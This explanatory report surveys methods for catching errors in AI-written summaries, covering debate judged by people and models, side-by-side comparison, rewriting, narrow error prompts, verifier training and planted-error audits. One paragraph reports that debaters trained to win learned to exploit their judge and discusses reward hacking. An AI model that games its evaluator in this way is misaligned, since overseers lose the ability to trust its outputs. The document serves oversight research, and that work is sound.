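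*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people and several AI judges. The questions covered scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only dealt with exploratory research. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

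| Judge | What the judge read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Exchange with one AI adviser, who argued for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, with weighted votes | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The three improvements after a debate are statistically significant, while the other two changes could be due to chance. Most AI judges did not improve as much after a debate.

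The improvement for people is encouraging, but they remain far from reliable. After a debate, individuals still chose the false statement 42 percent of the time, modestly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the second question concerned a different point within the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The judges also did not have to find an error, because the researchers told them which two statements to compare. Someone reviewing a long report must first suspect that one of its many sequences is wrong. Debate might settle whether it is, but only after a critic or some other method has flagged it.

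Training debaters to win could also teach them what a judge overlooks. Carro and colleagues describe two training studies from 2026 with different results. In one, debate led to less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) than ordinary AI feedback did. In the other, debaters trained on mathematics problems learned to exploit the judge, although accuracy rose.

### Comparing two versions

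A reviewer with a trusted version of a text can look for differences instead of searching the whole source. On SummEdits, having the trusted version raised GPT-4's score by 14 points for summaries of US bills and 12 for Shakespeare scenes, but only about 3 for everyday chats and sales emails.

Comparison also saves human reviewers time, because someone who has read a source once can judge about 30 edited versions of its summary. Laban and colleagues report that annotating this way costs about $300 per subject, compared with an estimated $6,000 for conventional annotation.

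Comparing a text with its original should help reviewers catch errors of order and cause, since a swapped sequence or a new "because" stands out when the two are side by side. This is practical when an AI system edits an already approved document, such as a contract or a medical note. A new summary has no approved version, but a reviewer can ask another writer or model for a second summary. If one puts the engineer's report before the collapse and the other puts it after, at least one is wrong, and the reviewer knows which dates to check. The comparison won't reveal a mistake that both summaries contain, which is a real risk because AI models often make the same errors.

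### Rewriting instead of marking

Reviewers usually mark an error by highlighting the wrong words. This works for a wrong name, but when events are in the wrong order, there may be no single word to highlight. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 40 people instead corrected chatbot answers directly in a word processor that recorded every change. Four people rewrote each of 150 Chinese answers, with help from either Google or GPT-4o, and took about four minutes per answer.

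The researchers compared the words that people deleted with the words that earlier annotators had highlighted in the same answers. They counted tokens and averaged over all the answers:

| Share of annotators who had to agree | Highlighted | Deleted in rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 195 | 269 |
| At least 75% | 87 | 226 |
| All | 30 | 157 |

People also agreed more about which tokens were wrong when they rewrote the text (76 percent raw agreement) than when they highlighted it (46 percent). Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting keeps people more focused and helps them find more errors.

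But one error can lead to many deleted tokens, so counting them doesn't show how many errors were found. One answer named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as the first film of the director David Sandberg and added that it had won the Palme d'Or. The correction named *Lights Out* instead and deleted the sentence about the prize. The two groups also had different annotators and search tools. Up to six people had highlighted each answer, and unanimous agreement is harder to reach among six people than among four.

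Rewriting might still suit the weak categories. People who highlight mistakes can read on if nothing looks wrong, but to write a correct sequence they have to work out the order of events. This advantage is plausible but unmeasured, because the study does not sort the corrections by type. Whether people had access to GPT-4o or Google made no significant difference to how much they deleted.

### Searching for one type of error

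If a reviewer tends to overlook errors of order, an obvious remedy is to ask for those alone. When Laban and colleagues tried this, models from 2023 could not keep to the type they were told to flag. GPT-4's published scores correspond to these counts:

| Type GPT-4 had to flag | Found, out of 25 | Other errors flagged by mistake, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 22 | 49 |
| Wrong name | 24 | 93 |
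| Negation | 24 | 85 |
| Wrong number | 25 | 78 |
| Wrong pronoun | 24 | 97 |

Giving models examples of the error did not consistently help. The researchers also tried a single prompt that went through the five types in turn, but most models could not follow it.

When the goal is to find as many errors as possible, flagging the wrong type of error matters little. When GPT-4 was told to look only for wrong pronouns, it flagged 121 of the 125 faulty summaries (97 percent), compared with about 78 percent under general instructions. The narrow prompt may have made it more thorough, or just more likely to flag any summary. The test included no error-free summaries, so there is no way to tell which from these results.

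Newer models still report problems they were not asked to find. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked four large models to locate statements that a source did not support. The models tended to report missing details as errors, although they were told to check only what the text contained. They also had difficulty with statements that were true but absent from the source. The best model had an F1 score of 0.67.

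In the same study, models described each error in their own words instead of marking it in a fixed format. This should make errors of order and cause easier to report, since a model can write that two events are in the wrong order without choosing which words to mark.

Training can help a model identify types of error, though it still does poorly on the types it identified poorly before. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Llama model on the verdicts, reasons and error types that a larger one had given for about 100,000 summaries. The small model's balanced accuracy at detecting faulty sentences rose from 57 to 73 percent. The table shows how often it named the type of error correctly. Guessing among the seven types would be correct 14 percent of the time.

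| Type of error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 29.0% | 52.5% |
| Predicate | 11.9% | 40.5% |
| Circumstance | 7.6% | 30.9% |
| Out-of-article | 9.2% | 28.5% |
| Grammatical | 24.0% | 22.2% |
| Link between statements | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Coreference | 18.2% | 0.0% |

The model went from naming no link errors correctly to naming a fifth of them, but its performance on entity errors improved slightly more. Oh and colleagues attribute its worse performance on coreference errors to their rarity in the training data, and suggest creating artificial examples of rare error types. *LongNovel*'s small model also improved after training on planted errors.

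None of these tests shows whether asking a current model to look only for false sequences or causes makes it find more of them.

### Audits with planted errors

An organisation can measure which kinds of error its reviewers miss by planting known errors in some texts, mixing these with sound texts, and recording how many errors of each type the reviewers find. A find should count only if the reviewer identifies the planted error. The organisation can use the sound texts to measure how many false alarms the reviewers raise.

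The number of planted errors determines how precise the result is. If the true recall is p and the auditor wants a 95 percent margin of error of d, the number needed is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a recall near 36 percent, like GPT-5.2-chat's for ordering errors, and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives

n = 3.84 × 0.36 × 0.64 / 0.10² ≈ 88.5

The auditor would therefore need 89 planted errors of that one type. Other aims require more:

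| Aim | Planted errors of one type |
|---|---|
| Within 10 points, recall near 36% | 89 |
| Within 10 points, whatever the recall | 97 |
| Within 5 points, recall near 36% | 355 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 36% to 50% | About 190 for each method |

An audit that estimates the detection rate for each of eight error types to within 10 percentage points would need 776 planted errors in total. The last row assumes that each method reviews a different set of texts. The formula also treats each error as an independent trial, so it is best to plant only one in each text. Several errors in one text are likely to be found or missed together if the reviewer is tired or the subject is unfamiliar.

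Some attempts to plant an error will produce the wrong type. If this happens 16 percent of the time, as it did in BUMP, an auditor would need about 106 attempts to get 89 usable ordering errors, and a second person would have to check every attempt.

The auditor's choice of errors also affects the result. For CriticGPT's tests, contractors had to confirm that an AI critic missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The natural bugs in the same study were easier for people, because a person had already caught them all. An auditor who keeps only the errors that one reviewer missed will make that reviewer look worse than the others. Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones, which makes the measured recall too high.

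An organisation can use the same planted errors to decide whether to add an AI critic. If its reviewers find 36 percent of the ordering errors and the critic finds 30 percent, the critic might still help by finding errors the reviewers missed. The audit should therefore include a third group of reviewers who work with the critic's comments. It should compare their recall and false alarms for each type of error with those of reviewers working alone.
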